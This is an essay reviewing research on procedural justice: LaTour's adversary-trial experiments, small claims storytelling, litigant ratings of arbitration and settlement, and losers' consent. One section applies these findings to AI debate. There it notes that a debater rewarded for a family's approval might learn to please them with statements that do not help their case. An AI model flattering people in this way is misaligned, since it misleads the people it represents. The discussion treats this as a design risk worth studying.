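LaTour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, added the three features that distinguished the adversary version of the espionage trial one at a time: a second attorney, loyalty to the accused, and the accused's choice of attorney. The 99 male undergraduates on trial, who believed they were innocent, each went through one of four versions, while 124 other students observed.

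| Procedure | Number of attorneys | Whom the accused's attorney works for | Who picks that attorney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single investigator | One | The judge | The judge |
| Double investigator | Two | The judge | The judge |
| Assigned adversary | Two | The accused | The judge |
| Choice adversary | Two | The accused | The accused |

Two summaries of the results seem to conflict. According to the article's abstract, the accused were significantly more satisfied than under the single investigator only when all three features were present. Diamond and Zeisel, reviewing the chapter on this question in Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book, wrote that each feature raised satisfaction equally. The chapter and the article probably report the same experiment, since LaTour's 1974 master's thesis already had nearly the same title as the article.

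Both summaries can be right if each step was too small to detect on its own. Suppose each feature adds one point to a satisfaction score and that, with about 25 men in each trial, a difference must reach two and a half points to be statistically significant. Adding one or two features would then produce no significant gain, but adding all three would. The numbers are invented and neither summary gives this explanation, but it fits both. If it is correct, it would be wrong to conclude that an assigned attorney is worthless to a client, or that choice is the crucial feature because it was added last.

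Likewise, the men who were found guilty were significantly more satisfied with the verdict only when all three features were present. They all believed that the verdict was wrong, so the three features together seem to have softened an undeserved loss.

According to both summaries, the observers' satisfaction with the procedure rose significantly only with the second attorney. An onlooker may be content that someone argues each side's case, while the person on trial also cares whether his attorney is on his side. The public can therefore consider a procedure fair when the people it judges do not.

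LaTour thought the opportunity to present evidence probably explained both groups' judgments. But he tested choice only with attorneys who were already loyal to the client, so his design cannot show how people would react to choosing an investigator who still worked for the judge. Attorneys also took part in all four trials, so he compared kinds of advocate and did not compare having an advocate with speaking for oneself.

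### With and without representatives

The twelve procedures that LaTour and colleagues gave to students in Chapel Hill and Hamburg come closer to that comparison. They include four pairs that differ mainly in whether the disputants speak for themselves or through representatives. The table shows where each procedure fell on the dimension the researchers labeled as the stronger side's chance to present evidence.

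| Disputants speak for themselves | Score | Representatives speak for them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 0.79 | Adversary hearing | 1.30 |
| Moot, a discussion that includes a third party | 0.87 | Moot with representatives | 1.11 |
| Mediation | 0.20 | Mediation with representatives | 0.78 |
| Bargaining | −1.82 | Bargaining with representatives | −1.00 |

The version with representatives scored higher in every pair, so the students apparently did not think a representative would take away their chance to be heard. The same dimension was closely related to how likely a procedure seemed to reach the best decision, so it is unclear whether they valued the representative as a way to present their own case or as a way to get better decisions. LaTour and colleagues suggested that people might expect a representative to be more expert and persuasive, but did not measure this.

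The researchers did find that students rated procedures with representatives or investigators as more pleasant. Their explanation was that a go-between spares the disputants a direct confrontation. Even so, representation had little weight in the students' preferences overall. Its weight was between −0.10 and 0.14 in six of the eight combinations of role and city. The exceptions were the weaker side in Hamburg (0.34) and the Chapel Hill students who did not yet know their side (0.46). All the students judged short written descriptions rather than taking part in a procedure where someone else spoke for them.

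### Telling one's own story

The anthropologist William O'Barr and the lawyer John Conley studied people who had to tell their own story in court. They began with more than 100 hours of tape from criminal cases in a formal North Carolina court. In one case, an ambulance attendant started to repeat what a colleague had said, and the judge told him to describe only what had physically happened. Witnesses in such courts generally may not report conversations, guess at other people's motives, describe their own feelings or stray from the question, as people do when they tell a story to a friend. Many witnesses told the researchers that they would never have gone to court, or agreed to testify, if they had known how little they could say.

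In *Litigant Satisfaction Versus Legal Adequacy in Small Claims Court Narratives*, O'Barr and Conley (1985) studied small claims courts, which handle disputes over small sums with few rules of evidence. They recorded 30 cases in Durham, North Carolina, and 25 in Denver. Lawyers appeared in only one of the Durham cases, and Colorado generally barred them from small claims court. However narrow the opening question, every litigant answered it with a story, usually in chronological order. A law school graduate who was behind on his rent knew he had no defense to eviction, but he spent several minutes describing his troubles and said that coming to court had at least made him feel better. A divorced man who failed to recover his belongings from his former wife also seemed to think the trial had been useful.

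O'Barr and Conley collected no satisfaction ratings and inferred satisfaction mainly from how people talked. The two kinds of court also differ in their rules as well as in whether lawyers appear, so the frustration in the formal court may come from the rules of evidence, which would bind a witness even without a lawyer. Their other work supports the general finding. In interviews for *Lay Expectations of the Civil Justice System*, small claims plaintiffs cared at least as much about the process as about the substance of their case. Endeavors' *Seeking Justice* (1992), an article about Conley's research, reported that litigants most wanted the chance to tell their story. But in eight California small claims courts, *Small Claims Court Litigant Satisfaction* found that satisfaction also depended on how helpful the staff seemed and how well people understood their legal rights.

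Speaking for oneself can hurt one's case. A man whom O'Barr and Conley call Norris sued a dry cleaner and a clothing store over a suit that came back from its first cleaning with a spot. He showed the court the suit and the cleaner's ticket, and acted out his conversations with the cleaner. He never said who was to blame, apparently because he thought the facts made it obvious. The magistrate accepted the cleaner's report that the material was defective and the store's claim that the manufacturer was responsible, and told Norris to come back later. O'Barr and Conley thought he had a valid claim against the store. They thought a lawyer would have added no facts, but would have opened with a theory of who was responsible and arranged the evidence around it.

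In Denver, a man whom O'Barr and Conley call Allen won compensation for a headboard that his movers had scratched. The referee, a lawyer, asked him short questions that fitted the legal theory that someone paid to take charge of another person's property is liable for damage to it. When Allen later spoke freely, he talked about how patient he had been, how much care he and his wife took of their things, and how absurd the movers' offer of $65 was. He came close to conceding that the movers would have owed him nothing if they had ignored his complaint. O'Barr and Conley doubted that this account would have won the case by itself, although they had too little data to say how storytelling affects results in general.

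Allen won his case on a different theory from the one he held. Though neutral, the referee did what a lawyer does in a formal trial and turned a grievance into a claim that a court can test. This can leave out what the person came to say. In another case, the parents of a teenage driver wanted to discuss whether parents should answer for a child who does not obey them, but the referee kept returning to the accident and the cost of the damage. Conley and O'Barr (1990), in *Rules versus Relationships*, found that some litigants describe their problem as a broken rule and others as a damaged relationship. A lawyer can probably speak for the first group with little loss, but must restate the second group's problems in terms of rules.

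### When an advocate carries a client's voice

None of these studies randomly assigned people to speak for themselves or through an advocate in otherwise identical hearings, so it is still uncertain whether an advocate's voice can fully replace a person's own. The evidence suggests that an advocate comes close when the client chose the advocate, can tell the advocate what to say, can count on the advocate's loyalty, and recognizes his own view in what the judge hears.

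Choice and loyalty have experimental support, though LaTour's results for the accused are clear only for the full set of features. How lawyers treat their clients also matters. *Clients' Evaluations of Lawyers*, which drew on a telephone survey and on focus groups of divorce clients, found that lawyers' style of interaction had the greatest effect on how fair clients thought the procedure was. The outcome had a smaller effect on their satisfaction with the lawyer. People who like their lawyer may rate everything about the case more favorably, but the finding suggests that represented people judge a hearing partly by how their lawyer deals with them outside it.

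The evidence for instruction and recognition is weaker, and comes mostly from the small claims stories and the plaintiff who wanted to see a judge. Recognition probably matters more when the dispute is about values. A client who wants money for a headboard may not mind which legal argument wins it, but someone who believes a hospital should never rank patients by age wants the judge to hear that belief, and may feel unheard if the advocate wins the hospital bed on a technicality.

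### Debaters without clients

AI debaters, as researchers usually set them up, meet none of these conditions. In some setups, such as Irving and colleagues' protocol, the debater picks its own answer, and in others experimenters assign it a side. In both cases, the people affected by the decision neither choose the debater nor instruct it. The debater is rewarded when its answer wins, and it has no client to represent.

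On LaTour's scale, such a debate falls between the double investigator and the assigned adversary, because its two advocates argue as partisans but neither represents anyone in the dispute. If people react to AI systems as LaTour's students reacted to attorneys, the public may find a debate fair because both sides are heard, while the people whose case it decides get much less from it. This extrapolates a long way from undergraduates in the 1970s, but it is a reason not to rely on polls of onlookers.

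The hospital with one intensive-care bed shows how a debater can be loyal to an answer without being loyal to the person who holds it. Suppose a debater argues for the older patient, who arrived first. Her family believes that every life counts equally, but the debater may do better with this judge by arguing that a queue is easy to administer, or that forecasts of the younger patient's survival are unreliable. The family could then win the bed without anyone having stated their reason, or lose both the bed and their chance to be heard. A human lawyer might make the same tactical choice, but the family could object or find another lawyer. Assigning debaters to views they would not otherwise defend may also make them less persuasive, since AI debaters have proved more persuasive when they argue their own view.

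### Choosing, briefing or correcting a debater

Operators could make the family the debater's client by letting them choose it from several models. This copies the last step of LaTour's design, but the choice means little if all the models had similar training, and the family may have no way to tell which one would represent them faithfully. Choosing a model also leaves the content of the argument to that model.

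Briefing the system gives the family more influence. Before the debate they could tell it their story at whatever length they liked, as the small claims litigants did, and mark the reasons that matter most to them. The system would then do for them what the referee did for Allen. But a debater rewarded only for winning will tend to drop a reason that matters to the family but does not persuade the judge. Developers could also reward it for the family's approval, though it might then learn to please the family with statements that do not help their case.

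With a right of correction, the family could read the debater's opening statement before the judge does and strike out or rewrite anything they do not believe. Only this one of the three arrangements checks directly for recognition. It would slow the debate, and nobody could review every reply in a long exchange. Some families would approve whatever the system wrote, much as many defendants at the Florida plea conferences hardly spoke. The operator could also let the family address the judge in their own words after the debaters finish, as the Denver referee let Allen do.

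Correction with a final chance to speak seems the most valuable of these, because it lets people check whether the debater is saying what they think and correct it if not. It depends on briefing, since a system that knows nothing about the family will need a lot of correction. Choice probably adds least while the available models are so similar. Speaking for oneself may also weaken a person's case less here than it usually does. Norris weakened his case by not fitting his story to a legal test, but there is no agreed test for how much age should count. A polished argument could still sway the judge.

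These arrangements work best for a single family. If the hospital wants a general rule for allocating beds, thousands of future patients have a stake in it, and people who favor the same rule may do so for incompatible reasons. A patients' association could brief a debater on their behalf, but each member would then depend on the association to represent their views to the debater. Using several debaters for each side would preserve more of the differences in their reasoning but would make the hearing longer.

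Researchers could test all of this by extending LaTour's design. They would randomly assign people to speak for themselves, to use a debater they had chosen, briefed or corrected, or to watch a debater with no client, and would give some people in each group an unfavorable verdict. Comparing the losers would show how much of the benefit of being heard remains when a machine speaks instead.

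## How did real litigants rate trial, arbitration and settlement conferences?

For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Lind, MacCoun and colleagues (1990) interviewed litigants in personal-injury cases in three American state courts after their cases had ended. The money won or lost had little to do with how fair the litigants thought the procedure was, even though people with real injury claims have medical bills and far more at stake than students in trial experiments, who risk a few dollars or an imaginary case. The litigants rated procedures that gave them a hearing above private settlement, but later studies found that people who settled were sometimes more satisfied.

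### Four ways to end an injury claim

Some of the cases had gone to trial, and the others had ended in court-annexed arbitration, a judicial settlement conference or a bilateral settlement. Court-annexed arbitration is a shorter hearing that some American courts require for smaller claims. The lawyers present the case to one or more arbitrators, who make an award, and a party who dislikes the award can usually ask for a trial. In a judicial settlement conference, a judge meets the lawyers, sometimes without their clients, and encourages them to agree on terms. In a bilateral settlement, the two sides negotiate without a judge, usually through lawyers.

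*The Perception of Justice* (Lind, MacCoun and colleagues, 1989), an earlier report on the same project, describes the claims as relatively small. The researchers interviewed 286 plaintiffs and defendants: 122 in Fairfax County, Virginia, 90 in Prince George's County, Maryland, and 74 in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Deborah Hensler, who helped design the project, had already worked on *Simple Justice* (1983), an evaluation of Pittsburgh's court arbitration program.

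| Procedure | Who decides the outcome | How litigants rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Judge or jury | Fairer than bilateral settlement; viewed more favorably than settlement conferences |
| Court-annexed arbitration | Arbitrators, unless a party rejects the award | Fairer than bilateral settlement; viewed more favorably than settlement conferences |
| Judicial settlement conference | The parties, with a judge's encouragement | Outcome less satisfying than that of a bilateral settlement |
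| Bilateral settlement | The parties | Less fair than trial or arbitration |

The litigants apparently rated trials and arbitration hearings as fairer than settlement conferences because they believed these treated their case with more respect. This ranking fits poorly with the idea that people want to keep control of the decision, since a litigant can refuse a settlement but not a verdict. The students in Chapel Hill and Hamburg, by contrast, had tended to see a procedure as less fair the more a third party controlled the decision. Perhaps the right to refuse a settlement does not feel like much control to a client whose lawyer did the bargaining and now recommends the terms.

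Lind and colleagues found that litigants liked arbitration because it was dignified and careful. Litigants had little interest in informal procedures with a lot of participation, although court reformers had expected them to like arbitration for being simpler and less formal than a trial. They also wanted an unbiased hearing and some control over how their case was handled and how it came out. Their attitudes to the procedure and the courts were closely linked to whether they thought their own lawyer was trustworthy and competent.

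### Money, delay and expectations

Litigants' judgments of fairness and satisfaction with the outcome had little to do with the objective outcome, the cost of the case or how long it took. Their expectations mattered more. If two drivers with similar injuries each received $9,000, but one had expected $6,000 and the other $15,000, the first would probably be pleased and the second disappointed. Litigants were also less satisfied with the results of settlement conferences than with those of bilateral settlements because the conference results were more likely to fall short of their expectations.

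These expectations can be badly wrong. Many of the small claims plaintiffs O'Barr and Conley interviewed as they filed their cases profoundly misunderstood the powers of a civil court and what they would have to prove. Someone who expects the court to investigate the other side may be disappointed by a competent hearing. Satisfaction that depends on expectations is also weak evidence that a result was good, because a lawyer can make a poor settlement look acceptable by persuading the client to expect little.

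The weak link between money and the ratings may partly reflect the sample. If all the claims are small, the amounts vary too little to explain much of the difference in ratings. But MacCoun reports that litigants with far more at stake in a federal court judged fairness in much the same way. Gender, income and race also made little difference to the ratings.

In their report, Lind and colleagues recommended that courts put improving the tone of the judicial process ahead of cutting costs or delay, and warned them not to save money by sacrificing qualities that litigants value more. This is sound advice about what makes people feel fairly treated, but weaker advice about how to spend a court's budget, because a two-year wait can harm an injured person who still calls the eventual hearing fair.

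### New Jersey's unexpected hearings

In the 1980s, New Jersey introduced compulsory, nonbinding arbitration for car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to clear a backlog of civil cases. The evaluation, which MacCoun helped to write, found that eligible cases took longer to finish and that more of them ended in a hearing. Few such cases had ever gone to trial, so arbitration mostly replaced private settlement, which fell from 92 percent of cases to 45 percent.

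In surveys, litigants' most popular reason for going to arbitration was to "tell my side of the story", which both plaintiffs and defendants rated as more important than winning or keeping costs down. MacCoun concludes that they were "voting with their feet" for something that a settlement between lawyers could not give them.

The surveys support him better than the drop in settlements does. The program was compulsory, so a case went to a hearing unless the parties settled first. Because the hearing was cheap and nonbinding, even lawyers with no interest in their clients' stories might have waited for the arbitrator's figure before bargaining. The litigants also gave their motives in a survey, where wanting to be heard sounds better than wanting money.

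Other research makes the litigants' answers easier to believe, though not all of it agrees. Relis (2002), in *Civil Litigation from Litigants' Perspectives*, cites a survey of medical malpractice plaintiffs in which fewer than half called compensation a very important objective. In an older study of small claims in Manhattan, 38 percent of litigants had used the lawsuit only to express their feelings and never meant to reach court. But British research by Hazel Genn found that people with legal problems generally cared more about compensation, or getting rid of the problem, than about an apology. How strongly litigants want to be heard probably depends on the kind of dispute.

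### Accepting an award

Whether litigants accept a nonbinding award is a better test of how fair they found a hearing than what they tell an interviewer. They risk nothing by calling the hearing fair, but accepting the award means giving up a new trial. Lind, Kulik, Ambrose and Park (1993) pooled data on civil litigants in compulsory arbitration in federal courts in nine states. In MacCoun's summary, accepting the award was more strongly associated with judgments of procedural fairness (standardized path coefficient 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). Perceived fairness had also predicted acceptance in New Jersey.

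This link with behavior is much stronger than the one Tyler and Huo found between fair treatment and compliance in California, where fear of punishment could also make people obey. Litigants have a legal right to reject an award, so their opinions of the hearing can affect the choice more.

The figures still do not show that a fair hearing caused people to accept awards. A party who dislikes an award may start to find fault with the hearing, and a client whose lawyer advises acceptance may think better of both the award and the hearing. The size of an award is also a crude measure of how good it is, because much depends on what the litigant expected. If the researchers had compared awards with expectations, the outcome might have mattered more. Accepting an award also does not necessarily mean believing that the arbitrator had a right to settle the matter, since some people will accept a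 decision they resent to avoid paying for a trial.

### Before the case and after it

Most field studies question litigants only after their cases are over, when they know the result. Shestowsky (2014), in *The Psychology of Procedural Preference*, surveyed litigants shortly after their cases were filed. Almost 500 randomly selected parties in California, Oregon and Utah read descriptions of the available procedures and rated how attractive they were. They preferred mediation, a trial before a judge, and negotiation between lawyers with the clients present to all the other procedures, including jury trials and both binding and nonbinding arbitration.

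*How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures* (Shestowsky, 2016), a second article from these courts, reports how 413 litigants rated separate features of procedures. They wanted to be present when their case was resolved, but they preferred a third party to have control, and particularly liked having an attorney speak for them. They least liked procedures in which they would speak freely with the other side. This seems to clash with their liking for mediation, where the two sides often talk, possibly because a mediator controls the conversation while leaving each side free to refuse the result. The preference for having an attorney speak also suggests that being heard need not mean speaking in person, at least for people who are only imagining the procedure.

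Litigants often do not get the procedure they prefer. In *Disputants' Perceptions of Dispute Resolution Procedures*, Shestowsky and Brett (2008) compared the views of litigants in Cook County, Illinois, before and after their cases. Apart from dismissals, nearly every case ended in a negotiated settlement or a trial, and only one went to mediation.

Shestowsky also followed the litigants from California, Oregon and Utah to the end of their cases (*Great expectations*, 2020). Of the 412 who rated the procedures at the start, 335 later rated the one that resolved their case. Among litigants who attended that procedure in person, those who settled thought it fairer than those whose case a judge, jury or arbitrator decided, but there was no such difference among litigants who did not attend.

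This is close to the opposite of what the injury litigants said. The two studies may have compared different things, because Shestowsky's settlements included mediation, which gives litigants some of the attention that a private deal between lawyers lacks. Adjudication also produces clear losers, while both sides must agree to a settlement. But these explanations do not account for another comparison from Shestowsky's study. *The Effect of Attendance on Litigant Perceptions of Fairness* (Shack, 2020) reports that people who attended their trial or arbitration thought it less fair than people who did not attend theirs. If attending were satisfying in itself, it should have raised the ratings.

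Shestowsky suggests that some lawyers may raise expectations that the hearing cannot meet, or give absent clients a flattering account of it. Among litigants who attended, initial attraction to a procedure did not predict how fair they later thought it was. Litigants gave higher ratings when they had a lawyer and when their case was shorter, so delay mattered more in this study than it had to the injury litigants.

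Studies of small claims are no more consistent. *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court* reviews earlier work in which one team found that people in mediation were more satisfied with their experience of court than people whose case went to a judge, while another researcher found no difference in satisfaction with the process. More recently, Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter compared small claims litigants who used mediation or a settlement conference with those who went straight to trial. Litigants who avoided trial felt more heard and were more satisfied with the judiciary, and cases that settled this way were less likely to return to court for enforcement within a year. A small claims trial may offer litigants less than a full trial with counsel.

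### Who ends up in which procedure

Almost none of these studies assigned cases to procedures at random. People who hold out for a trial may want a day in court more than people who settle, and so may enjoy it more. They may also be angrier, or have an opponent who refused every reasonable offer, and be ready to resent any procedure. The bias could raise or lower the ratings of trials. Statistical adjustment helps only with differences that the researchers measured, and anger is easy to miss. Litigants also tend to follow their lawyers' advice about which procedure to use, according to Shack, so the ratings may partly reflect which clients and cases lawyers steer toward each procedure.

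Lind's *Arbitrating High-Stakes Cases* (1990) had a better design. A federal court in North Carolina randomly assigned civil cases with claims of up to about $150,000 to its arbitration program. The evaluation covered 210 arbitrated cases and 74 others, and 132 litigants and 276 attorneys answered a survey. Arbitration cut the parties' costs by about a fifth without changing the outcomes or the time cases took to close, and it encouraged litigants to pursue their cases. Both litigants and attorneys received it well.

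Because cases were randomly assigned, this approval did not come only from people who had chosen arbitration. The promise of a hearing again kept people in their cases, which makes the New Jersey result look less specific to one state. But random assignment protects only the comparison between cases inside and outside the program. Whether a case settled before its hearing still depended on the parties, so differences between litigants who had a hearing and those who did not may reflect which cases settled. With 132 litigants, the survey could also have missed moderate differences.

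### A hearing or a contest

The injury litigants preferred the two procedures with adversarial hearings to the two with no hearing. The study therefore cannot show whether people would have been just as content with a hearing in which the judge asked the questions.

The litigants' reasons had more to do with the hearing they received than with the contest between the parties. They spoke of dignity, care and lack of bias, and people in New Jersey wanted to tell their story. In Tyler (1988), *What Is Procedural Justice?*, citizens' criteria included whether the authorities were biased and whether mistakes could be corrected. Which criteria mattered most depended on the situation, not on the person. MacCoun reports that even American defendants with long prison sentences were more satisfied when they thought the decision-makers were honest and unbiased. Inquisitorial courts can have all of these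 qualities, and adversarial procedure doesn't guarantee them. But contest may still help to produce them, for instance when a lawyer's objection stops a judge from overlooking something. The injury litigants also wanted some control over how their case was handled.

The people who run a hearing are not well placed to judge whether it had these qualities. *Perspective and procedural justice* surveyed tort and contract cases in a federal court and found that attorneys rated the procedures as fairer than their clients did, although both seemed to apply the same standards. *Perspective Differences in Trial Process* (Jones, Jones and Duron, 2018) found that judges and jurors in real civil trials largely agreed about matters such as how complex the case was, while litigants often had a different view.

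Dutch courts offer a partial test of whether an adversarial contest is necessary. Interviews with defendants there showed that people care about fair treatment even when a judge runs the hearing. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak also studied defendants with non-Western backgrounds, some of whom might have reason to distrust courteous treatment in court. Berryessa, Allely and colleagues (2022) explain in *Social Psychological Process and Effects on the Law* that the study examined whether past discrimination and a bad outcome interfere with the effects of procedural justice, and they take its findings as a reason for Dutch courts to promote procedural justice.

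## Do fair procedures lead voters and the public to accept decisions they oppose?

The injury litigants had cases of their own, and some had a hearing, but voters usually learn of a decision from the news and lose along with thousands or millions of others. Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a result and the institution that produced it "losers' consent." A hospital that adopted a general rule about whether young patients go first would need something similar, because most of the rule's opponents would never have met the people who wrote it.

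In experiments, people often think a decision is fairer when the public has a bigger part in making it, but that does little to make them accept a decision they dislike. Getting the result they wanted matters several times as much.

### Winners and losers after elections

After an election, people who backed the losing side tend to be less satisfied with democracy than people who backed the winners. Anderson, Blais and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Losers' Consent* that losers must "overcome any bitterness and resentment" and be willing to accept the result. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, they used the European Values Study of 1999–2000 to compare 18 older democracies with 15 post-Communist countries. *Losers' Consent* describes the gap between winners and losers as a persistent but not universal feature of democratic politics. How readily people accept defeat depends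 on both who they are and the political system in which they lose.

That system's influence seems to come partly from procedure. Referendums and other procedures that involve citizens directly can narrow the gap. In the United States and Canada, the gap widened after elections in which the side with fewer votes won, and losers' support for democracy fell. Those losers probably felt that the result broke the basic rule that the side with more votes should win.

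A narrow gap in political support between winners and losers can also mean that the winners are unhappy. Martini and Quaranta, in *What contextual factors bridge the winner-loser gap in political support?*, therefore separate the factors that shrink the gap from those that raise losers' support, using surveys from thirty European countries between 2002 and 2015. Studies that follow the same people over time find that much of the gap comes from winners growing more content after a victory, so a wide gap does not prove that the losers have withdrawn their consent.

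Hostility between parties makes defeat harder to accept. The Loop's *Losing the vote, losing the faith* reports that polarized losers became substantially less satisfied with democracy after the British elections of 2015 and 2019, with a much stronger effect in 2019. *Losers' dissent*, drawing on surveys from many countries and panels in Germany and the Netherlands, finds that losing lowers satisfaction more among people with populist views, who see defeat as evidence that the system is not working. *Winners' Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?* (Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason: dislike of the other party's supporters reduces the goodwill that helps people accept democratic norms when those norms go against them.

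The effect of procedure is hard to isolate in elections because voters do not end up on the losing side at random, and because scandals and recessions between elections can also change their views. Experimenters can control both the procedure and the result.

### Twenty-eight experiments in Sweden

Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, ran 27 experimental comparisons and then repeated the test on a representative sample. For the first comparison, they recruited 312 adults from among bus and train travelers in Gothenburg. Participants said whether local schools should ban religious symbols, such as veils and crucifixes. They then read that the municipality had either imposed or rejected the ban, and that either citizens in a referendum or expert administrators at the school agency had made the decision. Participants rated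 how fair the decision-making had been and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

The researchers traced the referendum's effect in steps, with perceived fairness on a scale from 0 to 1. People who read about a referendum rated the fairness 0.285 higher than people who read about the experts. Moving from the bottom of the fairness scale to the top went with a rise of 0.378 in acceptance. The part of the referendum's effect that runs through fairness is the product of the two:

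0.285 × 0.378 ≈ 0.108

The referendum also had a direct effect of −0.011, which brings its total effect to 0.097. Getting the outcome one wanted had a direct effect on acceptance of 0.323. It also raised perceived fairness by 0.196, which adds 0.196 × 0.378, or about 0.074. The total is 0.397, about four times that of the referendum. Each link between procedure and acceptance is fairly strong, but the indirect effect is their product, which is smaller than either.

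Nine of the comparisons took place in high school classes. The researchers gave each class an average of about $290, which the class had to either donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a party. The students discussed the choice, usually for about twenty minutes, and the class then decided by a procedure the researchers had drawn at random. In one version, the organizers rigged the result by making the class vote again if the organizers' preferred option lost. The table shows selected results. An asterisk marks an effect that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

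| What the researchers varied | Participants | Effect on perceived fairness | Total effect on acceptance | Effect of getting one's way on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum or experts, religious symbols | 312 adults | 0.285 | 0.097 | 0.397 |
| Referendum or experts, religious symbols | 97 political science students | 0.269 | 0.175 | 0.368 |
| Expert decision with or without discussion, class money | 118 students | 0.166 | 0.015* | 0.177 |
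| Class vote with or without discussion, class money | 96 students | −0.038* | 0.014* | 0.364 |
| Neutral or rigged class vote | 210 students | 0.102 | 0.135 | 0.249 |
| Referendum or elected council, ban on begging | 1,001 adults | 0.123 | 0.024* | 0.416 |

In all 27 main comparisons, getting one's way affected acceptance more than the procedure did. The procedure's total effect differed reliably from zero in only seven of them. Giving people a chance to speak had little effect. Students who could discuss the issue before an expert decided it rated the decision as fairer but were hardly more willing to accept it. Discussion before a class vote did not raise fairness ratings, perhaps because voting already gave everyone a say. The final row comes from the test on a random sample of Swedes, conducted when begging was a national controversy.

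The 27 comparisons are not independent, because they come from twelve rounds of data collection and some share participants. The classroom evidence is also thin. The researchers assigned procedures to whole classes, and some comparisons involved as few as six classes, so the classroom studies could have missed a moderate effect of procedure.

People may also accept a real defeat more readily than an imagined one. When students only read about the choice between charity and a party, getting their way raised acceptance by 0.51 and 0.53 in two small groups. When classes really had the money, the effect was between 0.11 and 0.36. The classes with real money had also discussed the choice among themselves, which may explain part of the difference. Hypothetical stories probably still exaggerate how badly people take a loss, at least a modest one.

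Esaiasson and colleagues conclude that a decent democratic government can do little to make losers accept a particular policy by improving how it makes decisions. This fits a comparison of referendums, councils and expert agencies, all of which most Swedes would consider normal. The rigged vote is evidence against extending the conclusion to crooked procedures, because cheating reduced acceptance more than almost any other change in procedure the researchers tried. One comparison among 210 students is weak evidence, but authorities may lose more acceptance by cheating than they would gain by refining a procedure that is already acceptable.

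The Swedish data also conflict with Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review, which found that procedure typically mattered more to people with poor outcomes. Esaiasson and colleagues looked for this pattern, but losers and winners responded to the procedure in much the same way.

### Why earlier studies made procedure look stronger

Much of the earlier research found a close connection between how fair people thought a procedure was and how willing they were to accept the result. Lind and Tyler note in their 1988 book that they often describe procedural justice as high when they mean that people feel it is. This shorthand is convenient, but it makes a finding about feelings sound like a finding about procedures. When Esaiasson and colleagues surveyed 500 articles in 2009, only 52 reported experiments that changed the procedure itself. Three of the 52 measured whether people accepted the decision,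 and none compared the procedure's effect on perceived fairness with the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance.

People's sense of fairness also depends on the result. In 25 of the 27 main comparisons, people who got their way thought the same procedure was fairer than people who didn't. A survey of people who all went through the same kind of hearing can therefore find a strong link between perceived fairness and acceptance that is partly the effect of winning.

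In surveys of federal arbitration and of Californians who dealt with the authorities, acceptance of decisions was more closely related to feeling fairly treated than to the outcome. But neither survey measured how much a court could change that feeling by changing its hearings.

The kind of decision may also account for part of the disagreement. Most research on procedural justice concerns an authority dealing with one person, such as an officer who stops a driver or an agency that refuses a building permit. The Swedish experiments concern policies that apply to everyone. Leung, Tong and Lind suggest that procedure matters less when people react to a collective decision such as a tax increase. If so, a family that wants a hospital's last bed might care more about how its case is heard than opponents of a general rule would.

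Esaiasson and colleagues accept that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over many decisions, which their experiments could not test. Remcho's conference paper *Determinants of Citizens’ Acceptance of Salient Policy Decisions* describes a wider synthesis, still under way, based on a search of more than 20,000 articles. It pools the effects of people's individual characteristics, the personal relevance of a decision and political polarization, but not the effect of procedural fairness, so even its final estimates may not resolve the dispute.

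### Reading a judge's reasons

Most people know a court only through its verdicts and the reasons it publishes. Robinson and Evans (2025), in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?*, tested whether the way a judge writes can win over readers who dislike the result. They used two disputes that divide Americans along cultural lines: one in which police ran a fleeing driver off the road and left him paralyzed, and one in which a city shut down a protest outside an abortion clinic. Participants watched a video, then read a news story that reported who won and quoted the court's opinion.

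Some participants read an opinion that called the case difficult and found good arguments on both sides. It restated the loser's argument and called it a good point, said that the winner had exaggerated, and mentioned that the court had deliberated at length. Others read an opinion that called the answer clear, dismissed the loser's account as wrong, and claimed that anyone would see the facts the court's way. These opinions differed far more than those of most real judges, which made an effect of fair reasoning easier to find.

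| Case | Participants | Gain in perceived fairness from agreeing with the result | Gain from fair reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police chase | 861 | 20% | 5% |
| Clinic protest | 1,785 | 33% | 3% |

Agreeing with the decision had about four times the effect of fair reasoning in the police case and about ten times in the protest case. Robinson and Evans measured legitimacy as readers' support for courts as institutions. Agreeing with the decision increased that support, but fair reasoning had no reliable effect on it in either case.

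About a third of the answers to questions about the opinion's tone were wrong. Among people who had noticed the tone, fair reasoning had a larger effect on perceived fairness but still no detectable effect on legitimacy. The most liberal participants gave a fair opinion they disagreed with more credit in the police case, but not in the protest case. Robinson and Evans suspect that part of the small effect comes from people disliking the one-sided opinion rather than liking the fair one.

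The Swedish participants stated their preference before they learned the decision, but Robinson and Evans asked people whether they agreed only after they had read the opinion. Some readers may have said they agreed because the judge impressed them, in which case part of the effect of the reasoning was counted as an effect of agreement. This makes the ratios of four and ten less certain, but it is unlikely to reverse the order, since the Swedish experiments found the same order without this flaw.

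MacCoun worried that courteous authorities could manipulate people. Robinson and Evans partly ease this worry by pointing out that if fair language cannot reconcile readers to a decision they think unjust, it is not much use for pacifying them. But their readers had no personal stake and never met the judge, so the result does not resolve his concern about a claimant whom an official receives politely in person.

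### When the issue is a moral one

The psychologist Linda Skitka argues that strong moral convictions about an outcome, which she calls "moral mandates", change how people judge fairness. Skitka (2002) studied people's views on abortion, civil rights and immigration. People with moral mandates thought the procedures of political institutions were about as fair as anyone else did, as long as the institutions didn't threaten their views. Skitka concluded that when a decision threatened their mandates, their earlier opinion of the procedures no longer counted, and "any means justifies the mandated end".

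In two experiments with newspaper accounts of a murder case, people who believed the defendant was guilty thought his death equally fair whether a court had sentenced him or vigilantes had killed him, and people who believed he was innocent thought it equally unfair either way. Whether the procedure was proper mattered only when his guilt was uncertain. This is close to what fairness-heuristic theory would predict. Many people feel no such uncertainty about abortion or about ranking patients by age.

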